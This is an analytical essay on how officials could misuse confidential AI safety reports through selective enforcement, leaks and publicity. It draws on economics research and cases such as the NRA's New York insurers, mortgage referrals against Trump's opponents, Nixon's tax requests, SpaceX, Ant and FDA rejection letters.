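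Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied water-pollution enforcement and found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom broke the rules. The threat took few resources to maintain because regulators seldom had to carry it out against these firms, which were not especially afraid of punishment. By the same logic, one well-publicised action by an official against a critic could keep several other developers quiet without further action. An absence of punished critics is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment, since it could also mean that nobody dared to speak.

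Career staff may also obstruct selective enforcement. An attorney general needs investigators and lawyers to build a case, and some may refuse to work on one they consider political. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they cooperate, and that without them the critic faces the same 2% rate as a friend. The $63 million cost of criticism would then fall to about $16 million. But staff can obstruct punishment more easily than favouritism, because an official can spare a friend just by leaving a case alone, and a junior lawyer who objects usually cannot bring it without approval.

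There are so few frontier developers that journalists and rivals would quickly notice if a state sued only its critics, but it would be much harder to show that politics was the reason. Developers have different safety frameworks, products and incidents, so an official can often find a respectable reason for treating two of them differently. Even a perfect pattern would prove little. If two of five developers are critics and the state sues exactly those two, a random choice of two companies would produce the same pair 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

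### How developers might respond

The formula treats the number of violations on file as fixed, but developers can change it. Heyes describes firms that invest in making themselves hard to inspect. If inspectors have to observe a plant from outside its fence, for instance, the polluter can buy more land and move the fence further away. A developer could do the equivalent by writing vaguer commitments, running fewer tests or interpreting its reporting duties narrowly. Heyes also discusses a model by Livernois and McKenna in which heavier fines for a violation make firms less willing to report it, so fewer fix the problem.

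Voluntary reporting is especially easy for developers to stop. Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, model a leader who controls a subordinate by holding damaging information about him. The arrangement can benefit both sides, because the leader can trust a subordinate who has something to lose. But the information might leak by accident, or the leader might release it after wrongly suspecting a lie. This risk may deter even honest people from taking the job if they have a choice. A developer deciding whether to share test results faces a similar choice. Officials who used the results against critics would receive fewer results in future and know less about the dangers the reports are meant to reveal.

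Publishing the reports would prevent strategic leaks of their contents, but not selective enforcement. In *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, Nalepa and Sonin (2020) studied politicians with hidden pasts in post-communist Europe and argued that opening the files makes blackmail impossible, since an official cannot threaten to reveal what is already public.

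## Cases of selective enforcement in other industries

A lawsuit against a former head of DFS alleges a bargain much like the ones in these models, in which an official overlooks some breaches in return for help with something else. New York has chosen DFS to receive its AI incident reports.

### The NRA's insurers

The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, used to endorse insurance for its members. Lockton, a broker, ran the programmes, while the insurer Chubb and underwriters at Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, carried the risk. One policy, Carry Guard, paid the criminal defence costs of members who shot someone and covered shootings that went beyond reasonable self-defence. New York bans such insurance because it protects people from the financial consequences of breaking the law.

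According to the NRA's complaint, reprinted in the *Petition Appendix* (2026) to a later court filing, DFS heard about Carry Guard after Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that wanted to stop the programme, approached the Manhattan district attorney's office, which met DFS in September 2017. DFS opened an investigation the next month and sent Lockton a subpoena. DFS found that the NRA had marketed Carry Guard and at least eleven other programmes without a licence.

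The NRA says DFS also learned of problems that had nothing to do with guns. Lockton advertised insurers' financial ratings and paid client groups according to the premiums it collected, and DFS considered both practices illegal. Lockton's programmes for veterans, optometrists and photographers allegedly had some of the same faults. If so, DFS had potential violations on file for much of the market and could choose which to pursue.

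In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The NRA alleges that about two weeks later Maria Vullo, then superintendent of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. She allegedly discussed a range of technical infractions in the market, said she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA, and made clear that Lloyd's could avoid liability for infractions in other policies if it helped her campaign against gun groups. Lloyd's supposedly agreed to scale back its NRA business and tell its underwriters to stop writing firearm-related policies, and in return DFS would pursue only the underwriters that served the NRA.

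Lloyd's risked more than a fine, because DFS regulates a New York trust fund that holds tens of billions of dollars of Lloyd's premiums. The NRA alleges that DFS also told Lockton it was interested only in the NRA, and that Lockton could quietly fix the same faults in other programmes once its penalty over the NRA programme was public.

In April, Vullo wrote to insurers and banks encouraging them to review any ties to the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". Lockton then agreed to pay $7 million and Chubb $1.3 million, and in December ten Lloyd's underwriters agreed to pay $5 million. All three settlements barred the companies from NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, including some that the NRA says were lawful, but allowed them to help insure the NRA's own operations.

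#### Vullo's defence

Vullo's lawyers argued in *Brief for Respondent* (McCord, Powell and colleagues, 2024) that she was enforcing the law against plainly illegal products. The investigation began four months before the Parkland shooting, and Lockton suspended Carry Guard in November 2017. DFS had punished unlicensed insurance before, including in a $50 million settlement with MetLife in 2014. Airlines and car-rental companies, which DFS does not regulate, also ended their NRA discounts after Parkland, so public anger could explain why insurers left.

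The lawyers also disputed the comparison with other groups. The NRA never alleged that DFS had let anyone else promote insurance without a licence or offer coverage for unlawful shootings. The veterans and photographers may have shared only the NRA's smaller faults.

The dates are also a problem for the NRA. Lockton announced on 26 February that it would stop serving the NRA's programmes, a day before the alleged Lloyd's meeting. McCord and colleagues say that Lloyd's could not sell these policies without a specially licensed broker, so Lloyd's had already lost the business that Vullo supposedly wanted it to give up. But the NRA alleges that the promise covered firearm-related policies in general, and that DFS had already frightened Lockton. According to the complaint, Lockton's chairman said in a call on 25 February that the company had to drop the NRA for fear of "losing [our] license".

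#### What the case established

All three companies admitted breaking insurance law, and in 2020 the NRA agreed in its own settlement to pay $2.5 million and stay out of the New York insurance business for five years.

The offer to Lloyd's remains an allegation. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged unlawful coercion, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. But The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) notes that the court assumed the NRA's factual claims were true, as courts do at that stage. Vullo's lawyer called the claims about Lloyd's false and untested, the ABA Journal reported. In 2021 a judge ordered the NRA to name the people at Lloyd's who it said could support its account, according to Insurance Journal (2021). In 2025 an appeals court ordered the remaining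 claims dismissed because Vullo had immunity, without deciding whether she made the offer.

In January 2019, DFS signed a further settlement with Lockton over similar violations in some of its other programmes, but it did not name the client groups or make Lockton drop them. A court had by then let the NRA seek evidence of selective enforcement, so DFS may have settled because it was enforcing the law evenly or because it wanted to appear to be doing so.

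The alleged bargain closely matches what sceptics fear about AI, but DFS needed a tip, a referral and a subpoena to get the information, whereas AI developers will have to send it comparable information routinely. DFS also licenses insurers and can negotiate fines with them, while the state Attorney General will enforce most of the RAISE Act. DFS therefore could not promise a developer that the Attorney General would overlook a violation, but it could decline to pass on a damaging report, and the Attorney General might never learn of it.

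### Mortgage records and Trump's opponents

The Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy a large share of American mortgages and hold files on the borrowers. Bill Pulte, whom President Trump appointed to run the agency, also chairs both companies. In 2025 he asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against three people whom Trump regarded as opponents:

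- **Letitia James**, the Attorney General of New York, who had won a civil fraud case against Trump.
- **Adam Schiff**, a Democratic senator who led the prosecution at Trump's first impeachment trial.
- **Lisa Cook**, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. She says the real issue was her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates, according to Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*.

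Pulte accused all three of misdescribing homes in mortgage documents. Lenders often charge less for a loan on a borrower's main home than on a second home or rental property, so a false description can be fraud. He accused Cook of describing both a house in Michigan and a flat in Atlanta as her primary residence, and of later listing the flat for rent. In *Response by Governor Lisa D. Cook to August 5, 2026, Notice*, her lawyer, Lowell (2026), denied any intentional wrongdoing and submitted an expert's declaration that she had not benefited from the descriptions.

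#### How Pulte got the information

Some of the evidence was public. American counties keep mortgage deeds that anyone can inspect, and Pulte's letter about James cited media reports. But loan applications and other papers in Fannie Mae's files are private.

Pulte may also have used internal Fannie Mae files. *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Kurtz, 2026) relays Wall Street Journal reporting that Fannie Mae's ethics investigators received internal complaints alleging that senior officials had improperly told staff to open the mortgage documents of James and others. The investigators wanted to know who gave the orders and whether Pulte had authority to seek the files. Pulte denies improperly pulling any internal files.

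The investigators took their concerns to the housing agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Joe Allen, the acting inspector general, sent a report to the prosecutors handling James's case, partly because it might help her defence. The administration later asked him to step down and dismissed about a dozen Fannie Mae ethics officials. In autumn 2026 Pulte moved to cut the watchdog's budget by more than 60%, and its staff told Congress the office would have to end nearly all its criminal investigations. Kurtz, a fierce critic of Pulte, calls this retaliation. Whatever the motive, these actions affected the people best placed to detect misuse of the files.

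#### What happened to the three

James's case went furthest. Pulte's referral pointed prosecutors towards her mortgages, and in October 2025 a grand jury indicted her over a different house from the one the referral had mainly focused on. A judge dismissed the indictment because Lindsey Halligan, the acting US attorney who obtained it, held her post unlawfully. Two more grand juries then refused to indict James.

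Prosecutors are not known to have charged Schiff. Kurtz reports that the Justice Department instead began examining whether Pulte and other officials had improperly shared information about the Schiff investigation with people outside it.

Trump tried to fire Federal Reserve Board member Lisa Cook in August 2025. The following June, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 (The New York Sun, *Supreme Court Allows Lisa Cook To Remain at Fed*) to let her stay for now because he had not given her the protections she was due (ABC News, *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member*, 2026). In October 2026, the White House set up a committee to investigate her (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). In mid-November, she declined to appear at the committee's December hearing, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined (ABC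 News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

No court has convicted any of the three. But Trump cited the accusation as a reason to dismiss Cook, and she was still defending her job in November 2026.

#### Was the enforcement selective?

Pulte has said that mortgage fraud threatens Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which he oversees, and that he will pursue it regardless of party. Pursuing fraud is part of his job, because the two companies lose money when loans are riskier than borrowers admit.

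But ProPublica reported in September 2025 that three members of Trump's cabinet had also described more than one home as their primary residence. They denied wrongdoing, and such descriptions can be lawful, for instance when someone moves. Pulte did not publicly refer them for prosecution.

Kurtz relays a report that Pulte looked beyond Democrats and examined the mortgages of Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official in Trump's administration. The report said some officials believed Pulte wanted information that would undermine Blanche and others and press them to pursue the investigations faster. If they were right, Pulte was using the files to pressure prosecutors as well as to accuse the targets.

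How closely the case resembles that of safety reports depends on how much Pulte took from private files, which is unresolved. If he used only deeds and news stories, the case shows an official choosing targets from public information. If he also searched loan files, he targeted political opponents with records they had supplied to get a mortgage.

### Nixon and the tax service

President Richard Nixon's aides wanted to use tax audits against his opponents. Tax returns suited them because millions of people must file them, the contents are private, and many returns contain a deduction that an auditor could question. In a 1971 memo, White House counsel John Dean asked how the administration could use "the available federal machinery to screw our political enemies". That year, a White House tape recorded Nixon saying he wanted an Internal Revenue Service head who would "go after our enemies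 and not go after our friends".

The White House received some confidential tax information through "sensitive case reports", which the IRS wrote to warn senior officials about investigations involving prominent people. In 1972, Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman learned from one of these reports that an inquiry into the businessman Howard Hughes had uncovered payments to Lawrence O'Brien, the chairman of the Democratic National Committee. Ehrlichman pressed the IRS to investigate O'Brien before the election. The IRS interviewed O'Brien and closed the matter without bringing a case, and Ehrlichman complained that the agency had stalled.

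In 1970, White House staff obtained a confidential report on a tax investigation involving Alabama politician George Wallace and his brother. Nixon saw Wallace as a rival for southern votes. Details soon appeared in a newspaper column, a few weeks before Wallace faced a primary election.

#### The officials who refused

In September 1972 Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked him to investigate them. Walters replied that this would be disastrous for the IRS. He took the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to congressional investigators.

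Walters's predecessor, Randolph Thrower, had also resisted White House pressure and lost his job in 1971. Walters could refuse more safely because Shultz supported him. Nixon complained about Shultz on tape but did not dismiss him.

In 1969, under pressure from the White House and Congress, the IRS set up a unit to collect information on political activists. The unit eventually held files on more than 11,000 people and groups. Its official purpose was to make sure extremist organisations paid their taxes. A new commissioner closed the unit in 1973.

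#### The administration's reasons and the findings

Nixon's aides believed that the IRS was full of Democrats who protected their own side. They also argued, with some justification, that earlier presidents had used the agency in the same way. Under President Kennedy, the IRS had run a project that examined right-wing groups. These arguments might have supported asking for fairer audits, but not sending the IRS a list of campaign workers.

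Congressional tax staff reported in December 1973 that they had found no evidence that people on the White House lists were audited unusually harshly. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment that accused Nixon of seeking confidential tax information for unlawful purposes and trying to start discriminatory audits. He resigned before the full House voted.

The tax files closely resemble safety reports because people had to file the information and the government had promised to keep it confidential. Both the attempts to misuse it and the resistance to those attempts are well documented. Whether a White House request led to an audit depended heavily on who ran the IRS and the Treasury at the time.

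### SpaceX and the California Coastal Commission

The California Coastal Commission reviews whether activities on the state's coast comply with its environmental rules. In October 2024 it voted 6–4 against a plan to let SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, launch more often from Vandenberg Space Force Base. Musk was then campaigning for Trump, and several commissioners criticised him during the hearing. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection quoted Commissioner Mike Wilson as saying of Musk, "Just last week that person was talking about political retribution."

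Musk discussed his politics in public almost every day, so the commissioners could learn about them without a confidential file. SpaceX sued, alleging that the commission had retaliated against it for his speech and was demanding a permit that it did not require of other launch operators.

The commission gave environmental reasons for its position. It also argued that most of the launches served SpaceX's business rather than the military and therefore needed a state permit, and that remarks by individual members did not determine its actions. A federal judge seemed unconvinced by that argument about members' remarks and tentatively allowed part of the case to continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Political Bias Suit on Launches Poised to Advance*.

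The two sides settled in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Musk Gets Apology From California Regulators as SpaceX Suit Is Settled* (2026) reported that the commission apologised for "improper" statements and promised not to consider the perceived political beliefs, political speech or labour practices of SpaceX or its officers. The commission said in its apology that the political comments were irrelevant to its work, according to Noozhawk's *SpaceX Gets Settlement Apology in Lawsuit Against Coastal Commission*. It also agreed not to require a coastal permit for SpaceX's launch programme at two sites. It admitted no liability or unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX, Musk Get Bias Apology From California Coastal Agency* (2026).

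The settlement leaves open whether politics changed the result. Some commissioners may have voted against the launches for environmental reasons and insulted Musk anyway.

SpaceX had unusually good evidence because the commissioners spoke at a public hearing. An official who opens an investigation after reading a confidential safety report leaves no public recording of the decision. An AI developer that suspected bias would probably have to rely on internal agency emails, witnesses or a comparison with how the agency treated its competitors.

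### Jack Ma, Ant and Alibaba

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, said in a speech in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that its regulators were holding back innovation. Ma also controlled the payments company Ant, which was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share offering in history.

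Nine days later, financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives and published draft rules for online lending. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering. The exchange said the regulatory environment had changed and Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing.

Regulators had a serious reason for concern. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but, according to its prospectus, kept only about 2% of the lending on its own books. Banks and investors bore most of the losses if borrowers defaulted, while Ant collected fees. The draft rules would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks.

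That concern does not explain the timing. Ant had published the 2% figure in August, and China's securities regulator approved the offering only days before the speech. Officials may have been preparing the rules anyway, since the central bank had already tightened its supervision of financial groups in September. But the Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to halt the offering after the speech angered senior leaders. Chinese authorities have not confirmed this.

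In December 2020 China's market regulator began investigating Alibaba for making merchants sell only on its platform. Four months later it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, equal to 4% of its 2019 sales in China. Alibaba accepted the penalty. The regulator said the practice dated from 2015. Merchants and competitors had complained about it publicly for years.

Later in 2021, the regulator also fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3% of its domestic sales for making similar demands on restaurants. This supports the official explanation that China was tightening its control of technology companies generally. The speech may have made Ma's companies early targets in a campaign that would have reached them eventually.

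Officials could act against Ant and Alibaba without a secret report, because Ant had published the fact that regulators cited and Alibaba's competitors had been complaining for years.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Source of the information | Well established | Unproved or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA's insurers | Activists, a referral and a subpoena | The insurance violations | The offer to Lloyd's |
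| Mortgage referrals | Public records and news reports, perhaps private loan files | Pulte referred three of Trump's opponents | Fraud by the three, and improper access to their files |
| Nixon's tax requests | Confidential tax files | The White House requests and officials' refusals | Harsher audits of people on the lists |
| SpaceX | Musk's public statements | Improper political remarks | That the remarks changed the vote |
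| Ant and Alibaba | A prospectus and public complaints | Ant's lending model and Alibaba's treatment of merchants | That the speech caused the penalties |

The Nixon White House sought to use information that people had filed in confidence, and Pulte may have done the same. DFS also held nonpublic information about insurers, but it got much of this by investigating them. China's regulators relied on public facts about Ant and largely public complaints about Alibaba. The SpaceX case is evidence only of political bias, because the commission had no damaging file on the company.

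Officials did not demonstrably use a company's own report of its safety failures to punish it in any of the five cases. The Nixon case comes closest, but the IRS refused the largest request. The NRA's allegation most closely matches the bargain itself, but the insurers involved had sold illegal policies, and no court has found that Vullo made the alleged offer.

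## How officials use leaks and publicity against companies

An official who finds nothing to prosecute in a developer's file can still harm the company by disclosing part of the file. The harm comes from how customers, investors and voters react, so the official does not have to prove anything in court.

Officials can use leaks and publicity against a company in five ways. They can leak a document anonymously, criticise the company under their own names, officially publish some documents and withhold others, pass a report to another agency or to legislators, or reveal that they are investigating the company. Leaking a confidential report usually breaks the law or the agency's rules, but the other four are often lawful.

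| Act | Who may do it lawfully | How easy it is to trace | How the company can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous leak | Usually nobody, if the report is confidential | Hard, especially if many people had access | Correct the facts or ask for a leak inquiry, without knowing whom to accuse |
| Statement under an official's own name | Officials with authority to speak, if they reveal nothing protected | Easy | Reply publicly, or sue if the statement is false |
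| Selective official publication | An agency with the power to publish | Outsiders know which agency did it, but perhaps not why | Publish the missing context, or ask for the release of comparable documents |
| Passing a report on | In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services; in New York, the DFS office | Agencies may keep a record that the company never sees | Object beforehand, if it hears of the plan |
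| Revealing an investigation | Usually the investigating agency, subject to its own rules | Easy, if the agency announces it | Deny wrongdoing, with no formal findings to rebut |

Passing a report on can make a later leak harder to trace. If ten people at DFS can read a report, and the office sends it to three agencies where ten people each can read it, 40 people could have leaked it. A developer could give each agency a slightly different copy, but a leaked page would then identify only the agency the developer gave it to, which may have passed it on. The US Constitution also shields members of Congress, but not agency staff, from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in debate, so a member could read a confidential report aloud there.

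### Why the government tolerates leaks

*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) studied leaks of national security information by federal officials, using agency records and about two dozen interviews. The laws against leaking were harsh, but in nearly a century the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media. Even among leaks that agencies had referred to the Justice Department or documented publicly, fewer than 0.3% had led to an indictment.

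The usual explanation for why the government punishes few leakers is that they are hard to catch and that a trial could expose more secrets. Pozen argues that tolerating leaks also helps senior officials, who often give reporters information anonymously. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers could tell that any leak it ignored had come from senior officials. Tolerating some unauthorised leaks keeps the source of all leaks unclear. Many disclosures, which Pozen calls "pleaks", fall between authorised and unauthorised. For instance, an aide might talk to a reporter without asking the boss, believing the boss would approve.

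Senior officials also leak more than junior ones, according to the journalists and insiders whose accounts Pozen collected. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of the current and former senior officials who responded said they had leaked to the press at least once. Officials leak to promote a policy, test public opinion, settle a grudge or embarrass someone.

Sagar (2013) disputed Pozen's explanation, arguing that legal, technological and political constraints prevent the executive branch from stopping leaks. If either is right, a developer cannot count on fear of prosecution to keep its reports secret.

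Leaking a safety report may be riskier than Pozen's figures suggest. Thousands of people may have access to a military secret, but California limits its summaries of internal AI use to staff with a specific need to know. One statute Pozen lists forbids federal employees to disclose confidential information from their work without legal authority, but it does not cover state officials, who receive the reports under the California and New York laws.

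### Publicity as a punishment

Agencies can also pressure a company openly. Gellhorn (1973), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, found that several agencies used publicity instead of legal powers they lacked or considered slow.

The Cost of Living Council, which ran President Nixon's wage and price freeze in 1971, used publicity to discourage companies from raising dividends. The freeze did not cover dividends, but Nixon had asked companies not to raise them. When six companies seemed to ignore him, the council summoned their chief executives to Washington by telegram and read the telegrams out at a televised news conference. It had told the executives beforehand that they would have no practical chance to rebut the telegrams. Five companies gave in at the meeting and the sixth within days, although the council later conceded that two of the six had not announced an increase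 at all. The council also telegraphed 1,250 large corporations asking for their cooperation, and no more dividend increases followed during the freeze.

The Environmental Protection Agency used similar tactics that year. It announced that it had asked the Justice Department to act against 35 industrial polluters, and its general counsel suggested that many or all of them might face criminal charges. The Justice Department took no action in 30 of the cases and brought criminal charges in three.

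Gellhorn thought the force of such publicity depended on how strongly the public disapproved of the conduct, how much the company needed a good reputation, how far the damage spread to the rest of its business, and how many people were likely to hear about it. A frontier developer is vulnerable on all four counts. Its customers trust it with their data, and a story about a model escaping its controls would get wide coverage.

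In its 1973 recommendation *Adverse Agency Publicity*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, accepted that agencies often need publicity to warn people of a danger. It objected to publicity that was misleading or excessive, or that served no authorised purpose, and urged agencies to publish rules for using it.

Most agencies never did so, according to Cortez's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, published almost 40 years later. The main exceptions were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Trade Commission. Cortez also examined more than two dozen lawsuits over agency publicity and found that courts were very reluctant to intervene. Courts usually review only an agency's final actions, and they did not count a press release as one. A company can do little except publish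 its own explanation, which may worsen its relationship with the agency.

### The Aurinia lawsuit

Companies can more easily tell whom to challenge when an official speaks in his own name. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, head of the FDA's drug division, questioned in a LinkedIn post the benefit and safety of a kidney drug made by Aurinia Pharmaceuticals. The company says its shares then fell about 20%, a loss of about $350 million, according to Particle News' *FDA Drug Review Chief George Tidmarsh Resigns as HHS Probes Conduct*.

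Aurinia sued Tidmarsh in November, accusing him of making false statements and pursuing a "longstanding personal vendetta" against its chairman, Kevin Tang (Berg, 2025, *FDA Official Quits As Aurinia Sues Over 'Personal Vendetta'*). The lawsuit alleges that Tang had removed Tidmarsh from an executive post at another company (McDuffie, 2025, *FDA's top drug regulator sued by Canadian pharmaceutical company*). It also alleges that Tidmarsh targeted other companies linked to Tang and sought payments through a lawyer.

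Tidmarsh, who resigned on the day Aurinia sued, denies those claims. He says he faced retaliation for opposing a new programme of rapid drug reviews.

The alleged motive was personal rather than political, and an official may sincerely doubt a drug that his agency has approved. But the case shows how much a few sentences from a regulator can cost a company. Aurinia could sue because Tidmarsh had signed his post. If he had expressed the same doubts anonymously to a reporter, the company would first have had to identify him.

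### How share prices react

*Strategic Public Shaming* (Zhang, 2018) measured what happened when a Chinese antitrust agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, publicised its investigations. The agency could choose whether, when and how to reveal an investigation. Zhang examined ten investigations the agency completed between 2011 and 2015, searched news databases to find who first revealed each one, and interviewed officials and lawyers.

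In most of the ten cases, the agency said nothing publicly until the company had spoken publicly or the investigation was over. But in three, it gave the news to state television or the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, while it was still investigating. In all three, the companies involved had resisted the agency. Officials told Zhang that they used publicity to push difficult cases forward.

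To estimate the effect on share prices, Zhang used an event study. She first measured how each share normally moved with the market, using 120 trading days that ended about a month before the announcement:

R = α + βM + ε

R is the share's daily return, M is the market's return, α and β describe the usual relationship between them, and ε is the part the market does not explain. The "abnormal" return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a share fell by 5% on a day when the market rose by 1%, and the share would normally have risen by 1%, its abnormal return was −6%.

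The clearest comparison is a July 2013 investigation of baby-milk manufacturers. State television named only Biostime, which had defended itself fiercely. The *People's Daily* named four more companies the next day, and neither outlet named the other three under investigation.

| Company | Named by | Abnormal return over three days | Fine, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biostime | Television and newspaper | −22% | 6% |
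| Mead Johnson | Newspaper | −5% | 4% |
| Abbott | Newspaper | −2% | 3% |
| Dumex (Danone) | Newspaper | −1% | 3% |
| Wyeth (Nestlé) | Newspaper | 0% | None |
| Fonterra | Neither | 0% | 3% |
| Beingmate | Neither | +11% | None |
| Meiji | Neither | 0% | None |

Biostime lost about 4.4 billion yuan in market value, 27 times its eventual fine. Mead Johnson's loss in market value was 24 times its fine. In another publicised case, two Shanghai gold retailers' losses were 80 and 114 times their fines.

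The 22% figure may overstate the broadcast's effect, because 9 points of the fall came on the last trading day before it. Biostime had already disclosed the investigation, so investors may have been reacting to that. But the three-day window leaves out a further 19% fall on the day after it ended. Over the first three trading days after the broadcast, the abnormal returns add up to −32%.

Beingmate is a useful comparison because both companies sold mostly baby milk in China and the agency was investigating both. Beingmate's shares rose while investors apparently thought it was not under investigation, then fell when it admitted that it was. Shares in Abbott, Danone and Nestlé hardly moved, probably because Chinese baby milk was a small part of their business. A leak about Google's AI models might similarly affect its parent company, Alphabet, less than a comparable leak would affect OpenAI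 or Anthropic.

Cooperating did not always spare a company bad publicity, although an official told Zhang that publicity depended on cooperation and not on how serious the company's conduct was. The newspaper named Wyeth, which had volunteered evidence and escaped a fine, but did not name Fonterra, which was fined.

State television also has a political meaning in China that a press release in California lacks. Zhang suggests that investors may have taken the broadcasts as a sign that some state-owned companies had lost political favour. Studies elsewhere have found smaller falls. Günster and Van Dijk (2016), in *The Impact of European Antitrust Policy*, estimated that share prices fell about 5% when a European antitrust investigation began and about 2% at the final decision, so investors there also reacted more strongly to the investigation than to the outcome.

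In a study of British financial regulation, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times their financial penalties, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. This suggests that a developer could lose more from a leaked report that customers' data was exposed than from a leaked report about a danger to the general public.

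### Why a partial release does so much damage

A true statement can mislead people who have nothing to compare it with. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US health secretary warned that cranberries from two states might contain a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. He would not say that other cranberries were safe, and most of that season's crop went unsold. Gellhorn reports that the government later cleared 99% of the crop, and Congress paid growers about $9 million. The secretary was trying to protect the public, but shoppers could not tell how small the contaminated share was.

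Readers of a leaked safety report would have the same difficulty. Suppose each of five developers records ten serious test failures a year, but customers assume that two is normal. If an official leaks one developer's report, that developer will look five times worse than its competitors even though its record is average. California and New York will publish only anonymised totals, which may not be detailed enough to correct that impression.

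The company also cannot easily supply the missing context, because the rest of the report may contain trade secrets or details of a weakness that attackers could use. If the company publishes only a few favourable passages, people may wonder what it left out. Investors may assume that an official would not have singled out a company without stronger evidence. Biostime's shares rose by 7% on the day the agency announced its fine, which suggests that investors had expected something worse.

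### Why a threat weakens after a leak

If a leaked incident report would cost a developer $50 million, the developer might give up anything worth less than that to prevent the leak. Once the report has leaked, the developer has nothing left in it to protect and may criticise the official more freely.

An official can keep some leverage by releasing one document and holding back others, or by using one company as a warning to the rest. The Chinese agency seems to have done the second. Zhang found that after the three publicised cases, companies rarely defended themselves vigorously and none challenged the agency in court. Lawyers cited the cases to discourage clients from resisting. Several carmakers and their dealers promised to change their conduct and cut the prices of spare parts before the agency had reached a decision. But the evidence comes from only three cases under one unusually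 media-minded director, and Zhang says the next director was less keen on the tactic.

An official who wants to bargain by threatening a leak also has trouble staying anonymous. The company has to know who can release the document, or it won't know whom to please, so that official becomes the obvious suspect if the document appears in a newspaper. A hint is safer for the official than an explicit demand, but the company may miss it.

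### Publishing everyone's letters

An agency can remove the threat of a leak by routinely publishing the same type of document for every company. The FDA has tried this with "complete response letters", which explain why it will not approve a drug in its current form. Companies themselves used to describe the letters to investors, and they rarely disclosed all the FDA's reasons, according to an FDA analysis reported in Pink Sheet's *Reader, Be Wary*.

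In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters, but Worst Pills, Best Pills pointed out that most were already public and all concerned drugs the agency had later approved. In September, the FDA released 89 more, from applications still pending or withdrawn by companies, and promised to publish future letters promptly.

Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) also warns that when the FDA publishes a complete response letter, investors and enforcers can compare it with what the company said and use any discrepancy in a lawsuit. If AI safety reports became public, a developer that had played down an incident would face the same risk.

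The FDA also kept some discretion because its officials decide what to redact. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* noted that one company's letter was mostly redacted and that the September batch concealed the names of the officials who wrote the letters.

In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing drug rejection letters. It called the releases "unlawful" and asked the agency to explain in writing whenever it overruled a company's objection, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed Pharma Files Citizen Petition Targeting FDA's Trove of Rejection Letters*. The FDA paused publication that month and posted 14 more letters on 10 July, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reported. One had stayed private for 11 weeks, while another appeared on the day its recipients announced the rejection. The pause explains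 this difference, and there is no sign that the FDA was favouring anyone. Still, a pause gives some companies weeks to present a rejection in their own words, and officials who controlled the timing could give that advantage to companies they favoured.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letters Dataset* (2026) reports that the agency planned to propose a formal rule in October 2026 that would "clarify and expand" its commissioner's discretion over releasing the letters. Depending on its wording, the rule could again let officials choose which letters to release, which they can't do when publication is automatic.

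### Leaks without a bargain

Some leakers want nothing from the people whose information they release. Charles Littlejohn, an Internal Revenue Service contractor, gave Donald Trump's tax information to the *New York Times* and the tax data of thousands of other wealthy Americans to ProPublica. He said he wanted the public to know how little tax some rich people paid. He did not demand money or silence from the taxpayers, so they could not have prevented the leak by changing what they said or did.

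Littlejohn's case is evidence that confidential files can leak, but not that officials use them to control people. It also shows that a leaker can be caught, although slowly. The *Times* published its first articles based on the data in September 2020, prosecutors charged Littlejohn three years later, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in January 2024.

Defenders of leaks argue that leaks usually help the public. The journalist Michael Kinsley wrote that "most leaks from large bureaucracies are 'good' leaks", as quoted in Government Executive's *The Government Isn't Very Good at Deciding What to Keep Secret* (2014). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* notes that the US government commonly classifies documents the public especially needs, including some that describe unlawful conduct. A leaked safety report from an AI developer could likewise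 reveal a danger that both the company and the government would prefer to hide.

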